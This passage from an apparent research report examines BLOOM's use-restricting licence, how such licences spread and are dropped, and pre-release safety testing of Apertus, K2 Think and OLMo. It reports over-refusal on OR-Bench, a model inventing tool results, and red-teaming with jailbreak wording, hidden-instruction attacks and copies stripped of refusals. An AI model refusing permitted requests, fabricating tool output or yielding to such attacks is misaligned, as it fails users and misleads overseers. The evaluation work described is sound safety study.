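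The argument from definition will persuade only people who already accept the FSF's idea of freedom. The RAIL Initiative uses "open" more narrowly, to mean that anyone can get, adapt and share a model without paying. The point about missing data and code is correct about the licence but weaker against BLOOM, because BigScience published its code and part of its training text anyway. The steganography case supports the FSF's last argument, since the disclosure rule would bar a tool for evading censors along with tools for deceiving the public.

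McDuff and colleagues answer critics by arguing that many teams cannot afford to write their own legal agreements, and that without a ready-made licence they often have to choose between releasing their work with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. This defence applies better to a developer unsure about releasing a model than to BigScience, which had planned to publish from the start. BigScience's realistic alternative was probably an ordinary open-source licence, so its restrictions are more likely to have limited how people used BLOOM than to have made the release possible.

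The FSF also recommends that developers entrust their copyrights to organisations with the resources to enforce them. Its advice is meant for licences without use restrictions, but it would also have addressed BigScience's main weakness. If the participants had assigned whatever rights they held to an existing foundation, users would have known who could grant exceptions and enforce the licence in court.

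Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They see compelling reasons not to enforce many private terms, which can discourage good-faith research and restrict competition. They concede that developers would then have even fewer tools against misuse. A statute would at least bind people who had never seen a licence, such as the shop in the earlier example. It would not have helped BigScience in 2022, when the EU was still drafting its AI Act.

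### How the licence spread

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking BigScience whether they could redistribute the model. They could, but the name RAIL did not make this clear, and Meta had recently released models under similar licences that allowed only research use. The RAIL Initiative therefore began to use "OpenRAIL" for licences that permit free use and sharing, subject to the listed restrictions. BigScience's general version, OpenRAIL-M, which any developer could apply to a model, is dated 18 August 2022 (BigScience, 2022). It differs little from the BLOOM licence, except that its wording also covers models that produce images or other content.

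The licence reached many more people through the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developers adapted BLOOM's text into the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, and people who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had to pass on its restrictions. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) on Hugging Face in September 2022, 1% of those with a licence. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) in January 2024. Only Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, was more common.

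McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few popular projects and their derivatives, so these figures do not represent 41,700 separate decisions to restrict use. Text-to-image models were the most common type under a RAIL. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

The share seems to have fallen since. McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs and the Llama 2 licence together made up about 26% in January 2024. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), using data up to April 2025, puts 114,797 models, or 19% of those with a licence, in a category that includes both RAILs and Meta's Llama licences. The two teams classified licences differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

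None of these counts separates universities from companies and hobbyists, so they cannot show how many university groups still choose such licences. Some of these licences were written with academics in mind. Researchers publishing at the conferences of AAAI, an AI research association, can use a RAIL that limits a model to research. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, wrote a set of licences with stricter limits on sharing and adapting riskier material. But permissive licences, which allow almost any use, covered 63% of the licensed models in Jewitt and colleagues' data, so a university that restricts use today departs from usual practice.

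McDuff and colleagues interviewed only four adopters, but the interviews give some idea of why teams reuse an existing licence text. One adopter, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, described licensing as "not our expertise" and said the work would have required resources the team lacked. A university group is likely to be in the same position, but if it copies BigScience's text, it also copies the uncertainty Mitchell found about who can sue.

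### Whether the restrictions survive

In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* still called for research on how effective these licences are. Several studies have since examined the narrower question of whether a model's licence stays with it as other people build on it.

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. The licence changed in 15% of these links, or about 48,000. Changes tended to be from restrictive licences, including the one for Stable Diffusion, to permissive ones.

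BLOOM's licence was among the 20 most common in these changes. When the researchers ranked the 20 so that most changes went from a higher licence to a lower one, it came eleventh, above Apache 2.0 but below MIT, so it does not fit neatly into the general drift from restrictive to permissive terms.

The 85% chance of keeping the same licence covers all licences, including permissive ones that a developer has little reason to replace. Laufer and colleagues do not give a separate rate for RAILs, so the rate for licences like BLOOM's may be lower. A change of licence is also not always a breach, because BLOOM's licence lets people choose other terms that include its restrictions. The standard Apache and MIT licences do not include them.

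In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada examined whether software complied with the licences of the AI models it used. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face. They checked that each program loaded the model, then scanned the program's licence files. The programs came from 136,375 repositories. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and a program violated the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, a program with a permissive licence used a model under a RAIL or similar licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with RAIL or similar licences led to a program with the same type of licence.

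*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program. To measure which licences were kept from one step to the next, it used the 87,639 chains in which all three had a recognisable licence. The table compares the results most relevant to BLOOM's licence.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | A model and another model made from it, all licences | 85% kept the same licence |
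| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | A model under a RAIL or similar licence and a program that uses it | 0.4% kept the same type |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | The same, for models that name their training data | 4.2% kept the same type |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | StarCoder, a BigCode model, and 321 programs with a known licence | 7 kept the same type |

The two studies of programs differ partly because the later one could include only models whose developers name their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. Even at the higher rate, more than 95% of programs lost the label.

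Losing the label is not always a breach, though. The researchers looked for programs that load a model by name, which often contain no weights and instead fetch them from Hugging Face, where the user can still find the original licence. The duties in paragraph 4 of BLOOM's licence apply to people who distribute the model, and a programmer who publishes only code may not be distributing it. Jewitt and colleagues take a stricter view in the 2025 study, reading most such licences as requiring programs to include the original terms.

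The violation rate depends heavily on the rules used to judge compatibility. It fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied a set of European Commission rules that does not account for AI licences. The 35.5% is therefore best read as the share of links that break the researchers' interpretation of the licences. The finding that the label usually disappears is firmer because it does not depend on that interpretation.

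Programmers also neglect simpler licence duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models and programs with permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Where a model came with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of programs kept the notice. Programmers therefore probably drop RAIL restrictions more from general inattention than from objection to rules on use.

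Licence violations are easier to correct when developers commit them through inattention rather than defiance. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that recommends a compatible licence, and it found one for 86.4% of the violations between models and programs. If Hugging Face and GitHub warned developers in this way, more users would at least learn that the restrictions exist. But the studies compare only licence labels, so they don't show whether a program's users follow the rules in Attachment A or whether dropping BLOOM's licence leads to harm.

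## Safety testing before release, from BLOOM to current university models

BLOOM's licence lists uses that BigScience wanted to prevent, but only testing can show how good the model would be at any of them. BigScience planned a large set of tests and eventually published many results, though most measured how well BLOOM handled language. Some university developers now test directly for misuse, and the Swiss team behind the Apertus model has given its testers a formal chance to stop a release.

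### The order of events at BigScience

Jernite and colleagues wrote that decisions about releasing and governing a language model "should be grounded in an extensive understanding of its capabilities and behavior". They published this on 28 June 2022, when BigScience had already made the main decisions. The order was:

- 19 May 2022: BigScience dates the licence, with its list of forbidden uses.
- 28 June: Jernite and colleagues describe the test suite as still in development. The licence and a model card are already public.
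- 6 July: the final training run ends.
- 12 July: BigScience releases the weights.
- November: the paper on BLOOM appears, with results from the tests.

It is unclear which results BigScience had when it released BLOOM on 12 July. The June post gives no scores. Le Scao and colleagues report bias scores in the paper but do not say when they ran those tests. BigScience planned to test the model during the last phase of training as well as afterwards, so members may have seen early figures from unfinished versions.

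BigScience also had less assured resources for testing than for training. The French grant supplied the supercomputer that trained BLOOM, but Le Scao and colleagues thank CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, and EleutherAI, an open research group, for donating computing time for many of the evaluations.

### Three kinds of evaluation

BigScience built its test suite much as it built its catalogue of training text. It asked all its members to propose tests, then held a hackathon to put the proposals into a common format. Jernite and colleagues divide the tests into intrinsic evaluation, extrinsic evaluation, and evaluation of bias and social impact.

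Intrinsic evaluation examines how a model represents language internally. In one test, the researchers ran sentences in 17 languages through BLOOM and recorded the numbers it computed for each one. They trained a simple classifier to identify a grammatical feature, such as whether the subject of the sentence was singular or plural, from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds, the model has probably encoded the feature. Bengali, Wolof and Yoruba had the lowest scores. A small version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion weights did as well as or better than the full model.

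Extrinsic evaluation measures how well a model performs tasks people might use it for, such as summarising documents or completing computer code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, BLOOM's first attempt was correct 15.5% of the time. Codex, an OpenAI model built for programming, scored 28.8% with less than a tenth as many weights. These results would help a company decide whether to build a coding assistant on BLOOM, but they are little help in judging whether BLOOM was safe to publish.

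BigScience's closest equivalent to a safety check was its set of tests for bias and social impact, which looked for harmful biases that members already suspected and measured how severe they were. Jernite and colleagues found that they could reuse little earlier work, because most of it dealt with English, assumed a different type of model or did not define bias clearly. They wanted researchers to build tests with people who knew each culture and to state which forms of bias a test covered.

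They also warned that these tests are "positive-only", meaning the tests can provide evidence of bias but cannot show that it is absent, even in the categories they cover. The tests are most useful for finding extreme cases and comparing models trained in similar ways.

### What the bias test found

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for stereotypes in English and French using CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. One pair is "Women can't drive", a stereotype, and "Men can't drive", which is not. The researchers prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence in each pair. A score of 50% means that the model showed no overall preference for stereotypes.

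The table gives the total and the six categories for which the results are most informative.

| Type of stereotype | Sentence pairs | English score | French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity or colour | 460 | 50.05% | 50.48% |
| Gender | 321 | 51.17% | 51.24% |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.25% | 48.49% |
| Social and economic status | 196 | 51.05% | 52.22% |
| Religion | 115 | 53.82% | 53.01% |
| Disability | 66 | 48.49% | 49.16% |
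| All ten categories | 1,677 | 49.78% | 50.61% |

Both totals differ from 50% by more than chance would easily explain, but only very slightly. Religion stands out most among these categories, but even its English score is only about four pairs out of 115 from an even split. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that their tests suggested "a limited presence of bias in the model".

A model that chose answers at random would also score about 50%, so some of BLOOM's apparent neutrality on CrowS-Pairs may be a failure to follow instructions. BLOOM was a base model, and such models do not reliably do what a prompt asks. In other tests in the same paper, BLOOM often scored close to chance when given a question without worked examples, and it improved a great deal after further training on varied tasks. If the same problem affected its CrowS-Pairs scores, fine-tuning BLOOM to follow instructions could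 have exposed biases that the test missed.

Averages can also hide biases in opposite directions. The English total is close to 50% partly because higher scores for religion and gender offset lower ones for nationality and disability.

Le Scao and colleagues list further limits. Researchers designed CrowS-Pairs for a different type of language model, so their earlier checks of its validity don't automatically apply to BLOOM. The test covers only two of BLOOM's 46 natural languages, and very little material existed for measuring bias in the others. BigScience wanted to serve people whose languages other developers neglected, but Yoruba or Tamil speakers can learn almost nothing from its bias results.

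The paper also summarises results from HELM, the suite of tests that the Alpaca team later planned to use. In HELM's English tests, BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

### How BigScience handled misuse

Neither Jernite and colleagues nor Le Scao and colleagues describe a test of deliberate misuse. BigScience forbade people to use BLOOM for impersonation, for example, but did not measure how convincingly it could impersonate anyone. HELM's toxicity score comes closest to such a test, but a model can produce offensive text without anyone trying to misuse it, and a skilled fraudster would want polite text.

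In the model card, members described the model's design and training, its foreseeable users and uses, and how people might misuse it or rely on it for unsuitable tasks. They also considered which measurements would reveal that the model made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Writing the card also helped them choose tests, but they were imagining what the model might do, so they could have overestimated some dangers and missed others.

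Jernite and colleagues called the card a "living document" that BigScience would update as people tested BLOOM on new tasks. But in the same post they wrote that the collaboration was winding down in its current form, and encouraged others to form new collaborations to continue the work. People who downloaded BLOOM in its first weeks had to decide how to use it before much of this evidence was available.

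### Apertus and a test that can block a release

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, develop Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. Like BigScience, they want to publish everything needed to study the model, including its training recipe. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

For that version, the team supplemented standard benchmarks with manual tests for dangerous or harmful answers, covering weapons, false medical claims, false claims about private individuals and propaganda in less widely used languages. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), says the team found room for improvement but no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release". The team had evidently considered a delay, a possibility that the published accounts of Alpaca and BLOOM do not mention.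 The team also opened a public page where users could report bad outputs.

Users soon reported that the model's answers could deteriorate badly in long conversations, especially when the user switched languages. The benchmarks had not measured this problem, so the team added an automatic measure of repetitive text to its tests for the next version.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a much more formal process for that next version. It has three stages:

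1. The team trains the model to behave safely with ordinary users. About 16,000 of the 3.7 million conversations used in the first stage of fine-tuning teach it to refuse, and later stages train it further to prefer safe answers.
2. The team runs public safety benchmarks on each version it might release. It uses only three of them to guide training and keeps the others for checking, since a developer who trains towards a test can raise the score without making the model safer.
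3. The team tests every such version by hand and gives outside organisations early access. The head of safety and security then recommends whether to release the model.

A single serious and likely risk can block the release. The head of safety makes a recommendation and so may not have the final word, but this is still closer to a veto than anything BigScience or the Alpaca team described. It also comes at the right time, after the model is finished and before the public has the weights.

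Users can remove an open model's safety training, so for each version it might release, the team also made a copy that no longer refused requests. It tested both to find out whether the model had dangerous abilities and whether it would refuse requests to use them.

### What the Apertus testers found

The team ran most of the manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it but the model's training data contained relatively little of it. The table summarises the findings in six of the nine areas.

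| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Weapons that kill indiscriminately | Even the copies without refusals gave no instructions sufficient on their own, and nothing beyond what is on the web |
| Cyberattacks | Limited usefulness, well below other common open models |
| Propaganda | The team could not produce text that free online detectors missed |
| Sexual abuse, including of children | Fewer harmful answers than the first version; the copies without refusals were no more helpful than similar altered models already available |
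| Dangerous health advice | The model consistently warned users, except in Serbian |
| False claims about private people | The model mostly refused or added warnings, but was more willing to accept an invented lawsuit in Serbian |

These results depend on what the testers assumed about an attacker. For weapons, they imagined a moderately skilled person working at home. They left out biological and nuclear weapons because such a person would lack the equipment or materials. They thought testing for these weapons was important for the most advanced models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one. The propaganda result is also only mildly reassuring, because few people run a detector on what they read on social media.

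Three outside organisations had early access for safety testing. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested how useful the model was for cyberattacks. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, examined the model's overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, a government institute specialising in nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had access to test whether the model could help with weapons. Xu and colleagues summarise Orange's findings and say the team judged that nothing from the two cyber evaluations increased the risk. They attribute no particular finding to Spiez Laboratory.

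None of the results blocked the release. On health advice and false claims about people, the team acknowledged the weakness in Serbian but proceeded because Apertus did better than other common open models. It made a similar comparison for sexual abuse. This is a marginal-risk argument like the one the Alpaca team made for releasing its weights, but the Apertus team had test results to support it. The argument is weak for health advice, because a Serbian speaker who follows dangerous advice is no better off if another model would have given the same advice.

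Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements. The team keeps its detailed test criteria private because they could help people with bad intentions, and offers its full review on request. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves most readers relying on the developers' short summaries.

The team also ran out of time for some checks. It did not finish adding a benchmark on how people relate to AI systems. The results of its manual tests on suicide and self-harm were too uncertain to report, and it did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. Xu and colleagues list these gaps in a table that compares their tests with two standard catalogues of AI risks, which makes omissions much easier to notice than in BLOOM's paper.

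### Languages the tests left out

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) points out that the reported safety tests for Apertus 1.5 included neither Romansh nor Swiss German. Romansh is one of Switzerland's four national languages, and the team had specially trained the smaller model to translate into it. In a blind comparison, human judges scored that model's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, at 77% on average, compared with 52% for the first version.

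The omission matters because the Serbian results were often worse than the others. For instance, the model refused fewer weapons requests in Serbian, although the team did not think this made it unsafe to release. It is unclear whether Romansh has the same problem, because the team improved the model's ability in the language without reporting whether its safety training carried over. BigScience had the same difficulty on a larger scale, as its bias test left out 44 natural languages.

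### What the benchmarks add

Benchmark scores help explain why the Apertus team relied so heavily on manual tests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of those that included wording written by people to get round a model's safeguards. Its rate across both kinds was 26.5%, down from 35.2% for the first version. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited ability, not its training to refuse.

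This is an honest position for the developers of an open model, but it will become less reassuring as their models improve. Apertus 1.5's accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, was already about two percentage points higher than its predecessor's. A later version could pass HarmBench more easily and still be more dangerous if someone removed its refusals.

Not every safety score improved. On a multilingual test, toxicity rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues describe toxicity as low throughout, which is fair for the absolute levels.

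The later stages of training also made both models far more cautious. On a set of difficult prompts from OR-Bench, most of which sound harmful but are not, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the team treats the figures as a trend, not an error rate. Still, refusing so many borderline requests gives users a reason to remove the safety training altogether.

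In a separate trial a month before release, the team gave the weights to 15 organisations, whose roughly 50 engineers and experts checked whether the models were ready for practical use. One organisation, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that made the larger model invent the results of software tools it was supposed to consult. The developers corrected the settings, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix. The fault concerned reliability rather than misuse, but the case is good evidence that giving outsiders early access can change what the public receives.

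### K2 Think and the trouble with averages

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a model with 32 billion weights that specialises in mathematical reasoning. *K2-Think* (2025) calls safe operation essential for an open release. The developers tested the model on 100 cases from each of 23 public safety benchmarks and scored it from 0 to 1 on how often it responded safely.

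| Area | Benchmarks | Average score | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.83 | 0.49, on physical dangers |
| Staying safe in long conversations | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73, on varied dialogues |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.35, on keeping its hidden instructions secret |
| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | 10 | 0.72 | 0.37, on harmful instructions hidden in other text |

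The developers averaged the four areas to get an overall score of 0.75, which they called a solid baseline. A model with perfect scores in three areas and zero in the fourth would also get 0.75, so the average can hide a serious weakness. K2 Think scored 0.99 on one set of harmful questions but only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks, and only the second score matters to someone planning a cyberattack. The Apertus team's rule that one serious risk can block a release avoids this problem, because a good result in one area cannot make up for a bad one in another.

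The individual scores are also imprecise. K2 Think responded safely in 56 of 100 HarmBench cases, which gives a rough 95% interval of 46% to 66%. This is precise enough to identify a weakness but not to tell whether a small change to the model has helped.

The developers ran these tests themselves. In their account of the red-teaming, they name no outside tester and set no score below which they would have held the model back. They published the weak results and said they were working to improve their public online version, though that would not change copies people had already downloaded.

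MBZUAI's next report, *K2-V2* (2025), took a similar approach. It claims strong safety overall for another of the university's open models, then lists the tests on which the model scored below 0.8. The lowest score was 0.11 on OR-Bench, because the model refused so many requests that only sounded unsafe. The developers describe the prompts in this test as entirely harmless, but Xu and colleagues think some of the difficult ones deserve a refusal, so the score is not a simple count of errors.

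The K2-V2 developers also admitted that determined users could get around the safeguards of even their strongest version. They did not try to hide its internal instructions because secrecy would conflict with their commitment to openness. A low score for keeping instructions secret may therefore reflect that choice, but a low score for refusing to help with cyberattacks is harder to defend on the same grounds.

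### OLMo on the same tests

Benchmarks are most informative when one team runs them on several models in the same way. Xu and colleagues did this with their own models and others, including Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The table shows their results in percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
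|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed (HarmBench; lower is better) | 26.5 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| Toxic text in several languages (lower is better) | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Questions that test for stereotypes (BBQ; higher is better) | 67.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Recognising hateful statements (ToxiGen; higher is better) | 81.8 | 86.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP; no preferred direction) | 53.5 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

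OLMo resisted harmful requests somewhat better than either Apertus model and knew less about hazardous subjects. The two company models were at opposite extremes on HarmBench, with the university and non-profit models in between, so a company's resources do not guarantee a model that refuses harmful requests. The ranking also changed from test to test. Qwen was by far the best at refusing harmful requests but the worst at recognising hateful statements.

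Another developer measured these figures for a later comparison, so readers can't infer from them what Ai2 knew when it released OLMo. Readers also can't compare them with K2 Think's HarmBench score, because the two teams chose different cases and may have judged the answers differently. A common set of tests, run before release by someone other than the developers, would solve both problems.

### The models compared

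| Model and release | Safety tests and main result | Who ran them | Could a result have delayed the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Bias in English and French, with little found; no test of deliberate misuse | BigScience; the HELM team ran separate tests | No procedure described, and no bias score dated before release |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | Informal trials that produced errors and misinformation; the 90 to 89 comparison measured helpfulness | The team | No procedure described; the team postponed its main safety tests |
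| Apertus 1.0, September 2025 | Manual tests of several kinds of misuse; nothing the team thought serious enough for a delay | The team | Yes, in the team's judgement |
| K2 Think, September 2025 | 23 safety benchmarks; 0.75 overall, with low scores on cyberattacks | The team | No minimum score set |
| OLMo 3 7B | Five safety benchmarks in a later comparison; obeyed 21% of harmful requests | The Apertus team | No, because the model was already public |
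| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Benchmarks and manual tests, including copies without refusals; weaker results in Serbian | The team, a security company and two Swiss government bodies | Yes, through a formal recommendation on release |
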